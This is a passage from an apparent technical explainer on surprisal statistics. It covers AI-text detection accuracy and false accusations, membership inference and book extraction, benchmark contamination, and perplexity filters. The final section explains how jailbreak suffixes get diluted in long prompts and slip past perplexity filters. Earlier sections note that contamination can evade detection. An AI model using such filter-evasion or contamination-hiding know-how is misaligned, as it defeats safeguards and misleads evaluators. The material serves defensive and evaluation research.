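- Classic RAID has human texts from eight domains, such as recipes and poetry, and counterparts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test portion has 34,119 texts.
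- Modern RAID uses the same prompt templates with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at their default settings (45,396 test texts).
- The peer-review collection has reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences in 2021 and 2022, written by people and by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.5 (22,164 test texts).

Every method except Binoculars uses OPT-125M as its scoring model, which has 125 million parameters and runs on an ordinary computer. Binoculars uses a pair of 7-billion-parameter Falcon 3 models. The main tests score only the first 200 tokens of each text, roughly a long paragraph, so that differences in length cannot affect the comparison.

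| Score (AUROC) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.852 | 0.634 | 0.562 | 0.506 | 0.631 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.964 | 0.786 | 0.629 | 0.733 | 0.799 |
| Binoculars | 0.893 | 0.632 | 0.692 | 0.537 | 0.628 |

Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.96 on GPT-3.5 to 0.63 on GPT-5.4 (0.62 in one of the paper's figures). At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 66% of the GPT-3.5 texts, 16% of the GPT-4 texts and 8% of the GPT-5.4 texts.

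The decline is real but less regular than the headline figures suggest. Fast-DetectGPT separated Claude Sonnet 4.6 from human writers about as well as it separated GPT-4, and Binoculars did slightly better on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4. Kempton and colleagues warn against reading too much into differences between collections, because no single large public data set spans several years of frontier models. On the peer reviews, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.289 for GPT-4o, which is worse than guessing, even with a post-trained model.

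Later work with more generators also found low detection rates. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite scientific text. The median AUROC was 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.67 for Binoculars, and at a low false-positive rate the detectors caught a median of 4.3% and 2.5% of the rewritten texts, respectively. Rewritten text is harder to detect than text a model writes from scratch, because much of the content and wording can come from a person. In *DetectAnyLLM* (2025), Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.84 on model-generated text, 0.53 on human text polished by a model and 0.50 on human text rewritten by a model.

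### Local signals that cancel in the average

One of the two reasons Kempton and colleagues give for the decline is that newer models are less overconfident, so they favor probable tokens less than GPT-3.5 did. The researchers infer this from the falling scores and from earlier work on overconfidence.

The other reason concerns the averaging. To examine it, they sorted the contexts in the Modern RAID texts into 50 groups of similar situations, using the scoring model's internal activations. Overall, the mean log-probability was −3.22 for human tokens and −3.05 for GPT-5.4 tokens, a gap much smaller than the differences between groups. In the largest group, the means were −1.78 for human tokens and −1.18 for GPT-5.4 tokens. In another group, they were −4.13 and −4.65, so the human tokens were more probable.

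A made-up mixture shows how an average can erase a consistent difference. Take two of the groups they report:

| Group of contexts | Human mean | GPT-5.4 mean | Assumed share of human tokens | Assumed share of GPT-5.4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to predict | −1.78 | −1.18 | 70% | 40% |
| Hard to predict | −4.11 | −3.32 | 30% | 60% |
| Weighted average | −2.48 | −2.46 | | |

The machine tokens are clearly more probable than the human tokens in both groups, but the overall averages are almost identical because a larger share of the machine text is in the hard contexts. In the extreme form of this effect, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, the overall comparison reverses.

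The remedy is to judge each token against what is normal in its context before adding anything up. Kempton and colleagues call this local calibration. They condense the activations of the scoring model's last layer to 25 numbers and add the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. From these 30 numbers, a small neural network trained on human text predicts the distribution of the next token's score, as a bell curve for most of the scores. A second network does the same for text from the generator. Each token then contributes

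ln [ P(score | context, machine) / P(score | context, human) ]

and the sum is the score of the text. This is a likelihood ratio, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma recommends, with both hypotheses estimated from examples.

| Score on GPT-5.4 text | AUROC before | AUROC after | Caught at 1% false positives, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.562 | 0.918 | 5.7% | 33.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, per-token version | 0.628 | 0.854 | 7.9% | 19.3% |
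| DMAP | 0.689 | 0.939 | 6.8% | 55.0% |

Calibration raised the AUROC in all 30 comparisons on the two newer collections. On GPT-3.5 text, where the plain signal was already strong, it lowered the AUROC of the per-token version of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.967 to 0.949, probably because the scores fit a bell curve poorly.

Local calibration needs labelled text from people and from the particular generator, about 2,000 texts of each in these experiments, while the plain scores need training data only to set a threshold. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the labels. DMAP is the fairest comparison, because its uncalibrated detector is also trained on labelled text, and calibration still adds 0.25. But DALD, an earlier method that fine-tunes the scoring model on the generator's text, reached 0.894 with the same training data and no calibration.

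The calibrated scores are also weaker outside their training data. When Kempton and colleagues pooled the three newer generators, calibrated DMAP detected 22.5% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, while DALD detected 45.7%. They also left one domain at a time out of training and tested on it. For GPT-5.4, calibrated DMAP's average AUROC fell from 0.95 on domains included in training to 0.84 on the omitted domain, and the share of machine texts it detected fell from 47% to 17%.

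### Scores that use the pattern of surprisal

Two texts can have the same mean surprisal but differ in how much surprisal varies from token to token. For example, surprisals of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 4, 0, 4 both average 2. Some detectors use this variation, on the theory that human writing moves between routine and surprising phrases while machine writing varies less.

Basani and Chen's detector, DivEye, reduces the surprisals of a text to nine numbers. Four describe their distribution: the mean, the variance, the skewness (whether a few tokens are far more surprising than the rest) and the kurtosis (how common extreme values are). Two describe the change in surprisal from one token to the next, and three describe how that change varies. A classifier trained on labelled texts then uses these numbers to classify the text as human or machine writing.

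*Training-Free LLM-Generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Lastde, a detection method that needs no classifier. Lastde slides a short window, three tokens wide by default, along the log-probabilities and measures how similar each window is to the next. A wide spread of similarities means that the log-probabilities fluctuate a lot. The method repeats this on smoothed copies of the sequence, combines the results into one number and divides the mean log-probability by that number to get a score. A variant, Lastde++, compares this score with those of 100 resampled versions of the text.

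An independent competition suggests that the pattern adds little to the averages. The organizers of PAN, a yearly text-analysis contest, tested the 2025 entries on texts the participants had not seen, some disguised to look human. *LOG-AID* (Titze and Halvani, 2025) reprints the ranking. Titze and Halvani's own entry feeds averages such as mean surprisal and mean entropy under two Falcon models into a simple classifier, and another entry has the same name as DivEye.

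| Entry | Mean of five accuracy measures | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.899 | 10.8% |
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.856 | 15.3% |
| diveye | 0.831 | 21.1% |
| LOG-AID | 0.827 | 24.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.818 | 20.6% |

All three probability-based methods did worse than a baseline built on word frequencies, which uses no language model. The lower four methods also had false-positive rates of 15% to 24%, which would rule them out for judging people's work.

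### False accusations of human writers

Suppose a school screens 1,000 essays, of which GPT-5.4 wrote 100. If the school uses Fast-DetectGPT with a strict threshold, set for a false-positive rate of 1%, Kempton and colleagues' results imply that it would catch about 8 of the machine essays and falsely accuse 9 of the 900 honest students. More than half of its accusations would therefore be false.

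Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which found that several popular detectors were biased against non-native writers of English, whose texts often have low perplexity. The detection company Turnitin replied that it saw a significant difference only in texts under 300 words. The evidence of bias against autistic writers is so far anecdotal.

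Groups of writers are hard to compare because they also differ in topic and genre. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing versions of the same document from before and after professional editing. They obtained 135,389 such documents, all by non-native writers, from an editing service. Most dated from 2018 to 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have been used, so any detector that flagged one of these as machine-written was wrong.

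| Detector | Older originals flagged | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Lastde++ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| DivEye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The rates in this table depend on arbitrary cut-offs. Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For mean log-probability, this flags any text that averages above −5, which almost any competent English does. The zero rate for Binoculars is also doubtful. The printed conversion flags texts with a high ratio, but the released detector gives machine text a low one. Unless Park and colleagues inverted the ratio first, their version would hardly flag machine text either. The test included no machine text to check this.

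Comparing each document with its edited version is more reliable. After human editing, Fast-DetectGPT and Lastde++ rated the texts as more machine-like, while MAGE, a trained classifier, rated them as less so. MAGE's false-positive rate on the older documents fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. The author and content stayed the same, so these detectors were responding to style.

Length causes a separate problem, which Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out mathematically. The average over a short text varies more from text to text than the average over a long one, so more human texts cross a fixed threshold by chance. If the threshold gives a false-positive rate of α at n₀ tokens and human texts have the same expected score at every length, the rate at n tokens is

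α(n) = 1 − Φ(z √(n / n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a share α of that distribution exceeds. A 1% rate at 200 tokens becomes 12% at 50 tokens.

Janga and Zhan tested this on encyclopedia, news and review texts. A Binoculars threshold set for 5% false positives at 200 tokens flagged 29.4% of human texts at 10 tokens, compared with the 36% given by the formula. With mean log-probability, the false-positive rate instead fell to 1.0% at 10 tokens, because the first tokens of a text have little context and look surprising whoever wrote them. Using a separate threshold for each length kept false positives at 5% on average, but detection was then weak. Binoculars caught 59% of machine texts at 200 tokens and 22% at 50, even though the texts came from two fairly small open models. Janga and Zhan recommend against basing any decision about an individual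 on a short-text detector alone.

Results can also differ widely between kinds of text even when the average is correct. At 50 tokens, a single log-probability threshold flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages.

Thresholds set on matching human text keep false positives near the intended rate. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh, where one widely available classifier flagged 81.4% of human passages. Training-free scores, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human Kazakh writing, flagged 0.6% to 1.4% of new human passages, although they missed much of the machine text. Commercial products can also keep false positives low. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and found very low false-positive rates for the verdict "AI". GPTZero's false-positive rate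 rose tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" verdicts and its less confident ones.

### Text from an unknown system

A labelled comparison gives a detection rate for the generators, settings and prompts in the test. An overseer who finds a suspicious text usually doesn't know which generator, settings or prompt produced it. The author could be a newer model, a base model with a careful prompt, or a model that someone trained against the detector. The DMAP experiments show that a change of generator can weaken the signal or even reverse it. The overseer cannot tell from the score that a reversal has happened.

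An overseer can estimate a detector's false positive rate without knowing anything about the generator, by scoring human texts of the same kind, length and language. This supports a claim such as "one in a hundred comparable human texts scores this high". Estimating the share of machine texts that the detector misses requires samples of the machine's writing, so a low score cannot rule out that an unknown system wrote the text.

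Reliably labelling text as human-written is also getting harder. Researchers can be confident that people wrote the peer reviews from 2021 and the manuscripts from 2018, because these predate the widespread use of language models for writing. They cannot be as sure about more recent writing, and people's style may have changed since then, partly from reading and editing machine text.

It is easier to test whether one particular model wrote a text, if the overseer has that model's weights. Text sampled from a model gives a flat DMAP histogram when scored by the same model, so a standard statistical test can reject the claim that the model wrote a text with given settings. The test needs no labelled examples. In the DMAP paper, Kempton and colleagues scored 10,000 tokens of Llama's output with Mistral. The chance that pure sampling from Mistral would produce such an uneven histogram was below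 one in ten billion. This rules out Mistral with those settings as the source, but the test would also rule it out for a text written by a person.

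## Training experiments and extraction tests for memorized text

A text may have low surprisal because a machine wrote it, but also because the model saw it in training. Training a language model largely consists of raising the probability of the training text.

Overseers look for memorized text partly because it makes test scores unreliable. A model could score 90% on a mathematics exam by solving the problems or by recalling answers from its training data. Memorized text can also be a problem in itself if it comes from private records or copyrighted books.

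Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, while extraction tests check whether the model can reproduce the text. The answers can differ. A model may have processed a news article once, among billions of documents, and be unable to repeat a sentence of it. It may also recite a passage from a novel that was never in its training data, because hundreds of websites that were in the data quote the passage.

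### Scoring a text for membership

The simplest membership score is the mean surprisal per token, which machine-learning researchers call the loss. Training reduces the loss, so a low loss is evidence that the text was in the training data. However, a nursery rhyme or a standard legal notice will have a low loss in almost any model.

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) lists several scores that build on the loss. Min-K% averages the surprisal of only the k% least probable tokens. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens with very low probability under the model, such as a name or an odd choice of word, while a text from the training data contains fewer. In the four-token example from the first section, the surprisals were 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 4.61 nats, so the loss is 1.73. With k set to 50,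 Min-K% averages only 1.39 and 4.61, which gives 3.00. A later version, Min-K%++, first compares each token's log-probability with the average at that position, much as Fast-DetectGPT does.

None of these scores shows what the loss would have been if the model had never seen the text. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, estimates this by experiment. (Researchers call such tests attacks because the field grew out of privacy research, where the tester plays an intruder.) The tester trains many reference models, built like the model under test, on random halves of a pool of documents, so that about half of the models have seen any given text. The tester then computes the text's loss under each reference model and fits two bell curves, one to the losses from models trained with the text and one to the losses from models trained without it. The score compares the heights of the two curves at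 the loss of the model under test:

LiRA(x) = p_in(loss) / p_out(loss)

Suppose a text has an average loss of 2.9 nats per token in the reference models trained with it and 3.1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If its loss in the model under test is 2.9, the likelihood ratio is 7.4 to 1 in favor of membership. That makes membership 88% likely if half of all candidate texts are members, but only 7% likely if 1% are.

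The nursery rhyme no longer misleads the test, because its loss is low in both groups. But LiRA works best with dozens of reference models, and most testers can't afford to train even one copy of a large commercial model.

### Models trained on known data

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran LiRA at a much larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a public collection of web text. They drew each training set at random from a pool twice its size, so members and non-members differed only by chance. Most tests used 128 reference models, and doubling that number improved the AUROC by only 0.2%.

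In the main experiment, each model trained for one pass over its data, with 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing.

| Parameters (millions) | AUROC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every size but never reached 0.7. LiRA is one of the strongest tests available, so scores that take less compute, such as the loss and Min-K%, should do no better under these conditions.

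Hayes and colleagues had expected similar values at all sizes and have no settled explanation for the dips. When they instead trained every model on the same number of documents (8.3 million), larger models were easier to test. All of these models are small by current standards, and the table has no trend to extrapolate to a commercial system.

Training text is much easier to detect when a model has trained on it more than once. For a 44-million-parameter model, detection had an AUROC of 0.620 after one pass through the data, and 0.744 when the same architecture trained twice on half as much data. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Texts that came late in training were also easier to identify, and longer texts often were too.

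LiRA's classifications of individual texts were often unreliable. For many members of the training data, the chance that LiRA would classify them correctly was close to 50%, and the result could change if the model processed its training data in a different order. Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members of one model's training data, 287 were not. Half of the candidates in that test were members. If only 10% had been, about 22% of the texts above the same threshold would have been members.

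Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested LiRA on models of images and shopping records rather than text. They trained the target models with standard measures against overfitting and assumed that at most 10% of candidate records had been in the training data. They set thresholds using only the reference models, since a real tester has no records known to be in the target's training data. Under these conditions, LiRA's precision often dropped from near-perfect to much lower. When they repeated the training, the strictest thresholds picked out very different sets of records each time, while the ranking of records by score was more stable.

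### Tests in which the date gives the answer away

Many earlier papers reported AUROCs of about 0.8 on large models for tests that need little compute, which is hard to reconcile with the results above. Hayes and colleagues attribute the high figures to the choice of test data. Companies seldom publish their training data, so researchers had counted texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and texts from after it as non-members.

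Old and new texts also differ in ways unrelated to whether the model trained on them. An article about a 2025 election has high surprisal for a model trained in 2023 because the names and events are new. An article about a 2015 election may have low surprisal even if the developer left it out of the training data, because thousands of other documents describe the same events. The test then measures the age of the subject instead of whether the article was in the training data. Differences in topic or source between the two groups can distort the results in the same way. In 2024, Debeshee Das and colleagues reported that "blind" baselines, which use only the text and not the model, beat the published tests on such data. When texts inside and outside the training data come from the same source and period, many of the tests that take little compute barely beat guessing.

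Methods from 2026 reduce the access a tester needs, but much of the evidence for them still has this flaw. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) presents a test for commercial models that return only text. At each point in a passage, the tester asks the model for the next word several times and measures how close the replies are in meaning to the actual word. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses such samples to estimate the passage's log-likelihood. The method repeats the estimate with text known to be in the training data placed before the passage, then with text known not to be, and uses the difference to judge whether the model was trained on the passage.

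Their AUROC was 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5, all commercial models from 2025. However, Yi and Li built the test set from Wikipedia events, with members added in 2015 and 2016 and non-members added between March and September 2025. Almost a decade separates the two groups, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the signal comes from membership.

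The method also needs correctly labelled examples placed before the passage. In a check on an older data set with an open model, mislabelling 6 of the 14 examples lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.49. This shows the contrast between the two sets of examples matters, but the sets also differ in date, so the model may be responding to the period they come from.

Yin and colleagues propose a method for testers who have the model's weights. They train a copy of the model further, rewarding it for completing the opening of a candidate text in a way that resembles the real ending. They hypothesize that this training recovers a text more easily if it was in the original training data. They also reward resemblance to the endings of other candidate texts, so that the reward doesn't simply teach the model the real ending.

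One of their data sets pairs different versions of the same Wikipedia articles to limit differences in date. The method had an AUROC of 0.606 on this set, compared with 0.457 for the loss and 0.454 for Min-K%. It reached 0.924 on a set whose non-members are scientific papers dated later than the members. The two tests also differ in models and kinds of text, so dates may not explain the whole gap, but 0.606 is the better guide to how well the method works when dates don't help.

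### Computing the chance of an exact copy

Extraction tests avoid much of this difficulty, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage word for word by chance. The traditional test gives the model the opening of a passage, has it pick the most probable token at every step, and checks whether the result matches the original. The result is only a yes or a no. A passage fails when a single correct token is the model's second choice, even if the model would often produce that passage in normal use.

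Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes or no with a number. The tester splits a passage into a prefix and a suffix and multiplies the probabilities of the suffix tokens. The product is the probability that the model, given the prefix, writes the 50-token suffix exactly. The tester can compute it by scoring the passage once and does not need to generate anything. Small differences per token have large effects over 50 tokens:

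| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole suffix | Average tries per exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.52% | 194 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | 70,000 |

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a 50-token passage as extracted if the model's probability of reproducing it is at least 0.1%, or one copy in 1,000 tries. At that threshold, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 0.87. Ordinary prose leaves too many word choices open for a model to predict 50 tokens in a row that well unless it has memorized them.

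Cooper and colleagues checked the threshold on text that the models could not have memorized. One such text was *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025, after the training cutoff of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix in the novel came within ten orders of magnitude of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. They could extract text in only four places, including a quotation from the King James Bible and one from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

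A successful extraction is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, but the Phi 4 result shows that the source may be a website that quotes the book. To argue that a developer used the book itself, a tester needs passages that other sources rarely repeat.

Failure to extract a text is weak evidence that it was absent from the training data. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the training texts among the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated highest. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of one exact copy. LiRA had detected a slight shift in probability, which was too small to make the model likely to reproduce the text.

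### How much open models hold of particular books

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, using the first half of the window as the prefix and the second half as the suffix. They measured coverage as the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one suffix whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

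All 200 books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. Cooper and colleagues chose 100 at random. The other 100 included popular and obscure titles as well as works by authors who had sued Meta, so the sample cannot show how common heavy memorization is across Books3.

The differences between books and models are enormous:

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
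|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

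All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels. For most of the 200 books, most models yielded little or nothing beyond the copyright notice. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. It had also memorized about half of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% and 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Newer Llama models had usually memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size.

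An average extraction rate hides differences between books. When Cooper and colleagues drew passages at random from Books3, they could extract only about 0.6% of them from Llama 3.1 70B. A defendant can therefore be right that memorization is rare even if a novelist finds a whole book in the model.

The coverage figures are lower bounds, partly because longer prefixes can extract more text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

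The test supplies genuine text before every suffix, so high coverage does not show that a user can obtain a whole book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* from its opening words, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The only other text they supplied was a heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE", whenever the model stopped generating at the end of a chapter.

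These results matter for the dozens of copyright lawsuits over language models in the United States. If a court decided that a model's weights contain a copy of a book, each download of an open model could count as distributing that copy. But Cooper and colleagues think the variation in memorization makes class actions a poor fit for memorization claims, because class members must share the same basic facts. For example, the models they tested had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, a lead plaintiff against Meta.

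### Leaked test questions and reinforcement learning

Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, or deliberately, because a developer wants a higher leaderboard rank. Detecting it requires membership inference, which means determining whether a given text was in the training data. The usual scores for this can fail on models that reason at length before answering.

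Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models. In one experiment, they randomly split each of six mathematics and science benchmarks in half and included one half in the supervised fine-tuning (training on worked answers) of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They then continued with reinforcement learning on clean questions, in which the model generates its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reasoning models.

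A detector usually has only the benchmark's questions and final answers, not the worked solutions used in training. Wang and colleagues therefore had each model answer every question eight times and computed the membership scores on those answers.

| Training | Mean benchmark score | AUROC of the loss | AUROC of LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.4% | | |
| Clean fine-tuning, then clean reinforcement learning | 40.5% | | |
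| Contaminated fine-tuning | 47.2% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Contaminated fine-tuning, then clean reinforcement learning | 45.6% | 0.61 | 0.80 |

After both stages, the contaminated model kept most of its advantage, still scoring five percentage points higher than the model that had never trained on the leaked questions. But the loss had become much less useful for finding those questions. In a longer run of 156 steps, the loss and Min-K% performed close to chance, and many developers train for far longer.

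LiRA lost less in the shorter run, which suggests that a trace of the leaked questions remained and that a good baseline could still reveal it. But LiRA requires data similar to the developer's training data, which an outside tester may not have.

Wang and colleagues continued supervised fine-tuning on clean data for four more passes, and the contamination remained detectable. This suggests that not all further training makes the old traces fade. They attribute the fading to clipping, a feature of the algorithm.

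GRPO generates a batch of answers and then updates the model on them. With each update, the model moves further from the version that wrote the answers. The algorithm therefore weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clipping removes the token's influence once that ratio moves too far from 1. Wang and colleagues argue that correct answers to unfamiliar questions vary more in probability, so clipping removes more of the unusual ones. The remaining answers push the model toward its typical solutions. Because the model started out less confident on unfamiliar questions, it has more room to gain confidence on them, and the confidence gap between them and the leaked questions narrows.

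The experiments give good evidence that clipping lowers the AUROC of the loss. GRPO left it at 0.73 without clipping and 0.61 with clipping. RAFT, a simpler method that trains only on correct answers and uses no clipping, left it at 0.78, while a version with clipping lowered it to 0.58. The mathematical derivation is less convincing because it assumes that reinforcement learning includes the benchmark questions, while the main experiment used clean questions.

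The loss is fragile here because the detector scores answers that the model has just written, and the average surprisal of a model's own text is its entropy. The loss therefore mostly measures how strongly the model favors particular ways of answering. Reinforcement learning generally strengthens these preferences, whether or not the model has seen the question before. A developer can therefore weaken the signal unintentionally, which matters for other monitors that use a model's probabilities.

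Contamination can also go undetected without reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues took models that already reasoned well and, as the last training step, fine-tuned them on leaked questions with worked solutions. One 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but most detectors performed close to chance. The model had also become more confident on the half of each benchmark it had not seen, so comparing the two halves did little to expose the contamination. Part of the score increase may therefore come from practice with that style of question rather than recall of particular answers.

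### Tests that use entropy or internal activations

Leaked questions can also enter during reinforcement learning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, explain why the usual scores are poorly suited to detecting these leaks. Supervised training raises the probability of a fixed text, but reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, so there is no fixed text whose surprisal would be suspiciously low. Such leaks may also do less harm. In the short runs by Wang and colleagues, they gave the model no significant advantage over clean reinforcement learning.

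Tao and colleagues look for a different trace. When a model has repeatedly earned rewards on a question, it tends to settle on one line of reasoning. Low entropy alone does not reveal this, because reinforcement learning lowers entropy on unfamiliar questions as well. Their method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can leave its usual path:

1. The model answers the question, picking the most probable token at each step, and the tester records the entropy at every token.
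2. The tester shows the model its answer, asks for a different solution, and records the entropies again.
3. The tester computes the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences and multiplies it by the length of the shorter answer divided by that of the longer one.

If the answers have 800 and 1,000 tokens and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.72. A high score suggests that the model took the same approach despite the request, and therefore that the question was in its training data. To test this, Tao and colleagues added competition mathematics problems and logic puzzles to the reinforcement learning data of several small models. They report AUROCs up to 30% higher than those of earlier methods, most of which performed close to chance.

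In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) test for memorized questions using the model's internal activations. They write several variants of a question, blank out key information in each, and measure how the activations change in every layer. They expect the activations for a memorized question to depend unusually strongly on its exact details, and to vary less when they reword the blanked version. They compare each of three such measures with its values on questions known to be clean, then combine the results into one score.

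They tested the method on three open models whose reinforcement learning data are public:

| Score (AUROC) | Eurus | LIMR | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Min-K% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

No score worked on all three models. Self-Critique did best on Eurus but worse than chance on the other two, and no score did much better than chance on OLMo. Perplexity did surprisingly well on Eurus and LIMR, given the argument that reinforcement learning leaves no detectable signal in the likelihood.

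The test is too small to settle which method is better. It has 30 members and 30 non-members per model, so an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.07. Dates again confound the comparison, because all the non-members come from a 2026 competition and the members come from the models' earlier training sets. A fairer test would randomly split one set of problems into members and non-members before training, as Hayes and colleagues did with web text.

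## Tests of perplexity filters on hostile and unfamiliar inputs

A perplexity filter scores each prompt sent to an AI system and rejects any whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. It therefore flags high surprisal, whereas detectors of machine-written or memorized text flag low surprisal. The filter can require almost no extra computation, because the system's own model computes the necessary probabilities when it processes the prompt.

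Researchers first proposed perplexity filters to catch one kind of jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for a short string that has this effect when added to the end of a harmful request. The strings were gibberish, so high perplexity seemed an obvious way to spot them.

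### Why filters use windows

Suppose the ordinary text in a prompt averages 3 nats of surprisal per token, and someone appends 20 tokens of gibberish that average 9 nats.

| Ordinary tokens | Gibberish tokens | Mean surprisal (nats) | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Perplexity of the gibberish alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.00 | 403 | 8,103 |
| 100 | 20 | 4.00 | 55 | 8,103 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.12 | 23 | 8,103 |
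| 1,000 | 0 | 3.00 | 20 | |

With a threshold of 60, the filter would catch the first prompt and miss the next two. The general formula is

mean surprisal = a + (b − a) × s / n

where a and b are the mean surprisals of the request and the suffix, s is the length of the suffix and n is the length of the whole prompt. It assumes that the request doesn't affect how surprising the suffix is.

The same arithmetic explains a pattern that Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas noticed in 2023. When they plotted the perplexity of attack prompts against length, both on logarithmic scales, the points fell along a downward line. A later reanalysis reproduced the line by simulating prompts from just four quantities: the lengths and perplexities of the request and the suffix. Much of the pattern is therefore an artifact of averaging rather than a property of attacks. In prompts of nearly 1,000 tokens, a real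 attack suffix became hard to distinguish from a harmless placeholder of 20 exclamation marks.

A windowed filter avoids the dilution by splitting the prompt into short chunks, computing the perplexity of each, and comparing the highest with the threshold. *SCI-Defense* (2026) applies such a filter, with GPT-2 scoring 10-token windows, to product descriptions manipulated to raise an item's position in an AI-generated ranking.

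A filter that checks perplexity in windows is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long prompt, because a long prompt has more windows. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary 10-token windows exceeds the threshold, and windows vary independently. A 50-token prompt has five windows and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, while a 1,000-token prompt has 100 windows and a 9.5% chance.

### Gibberish attacks

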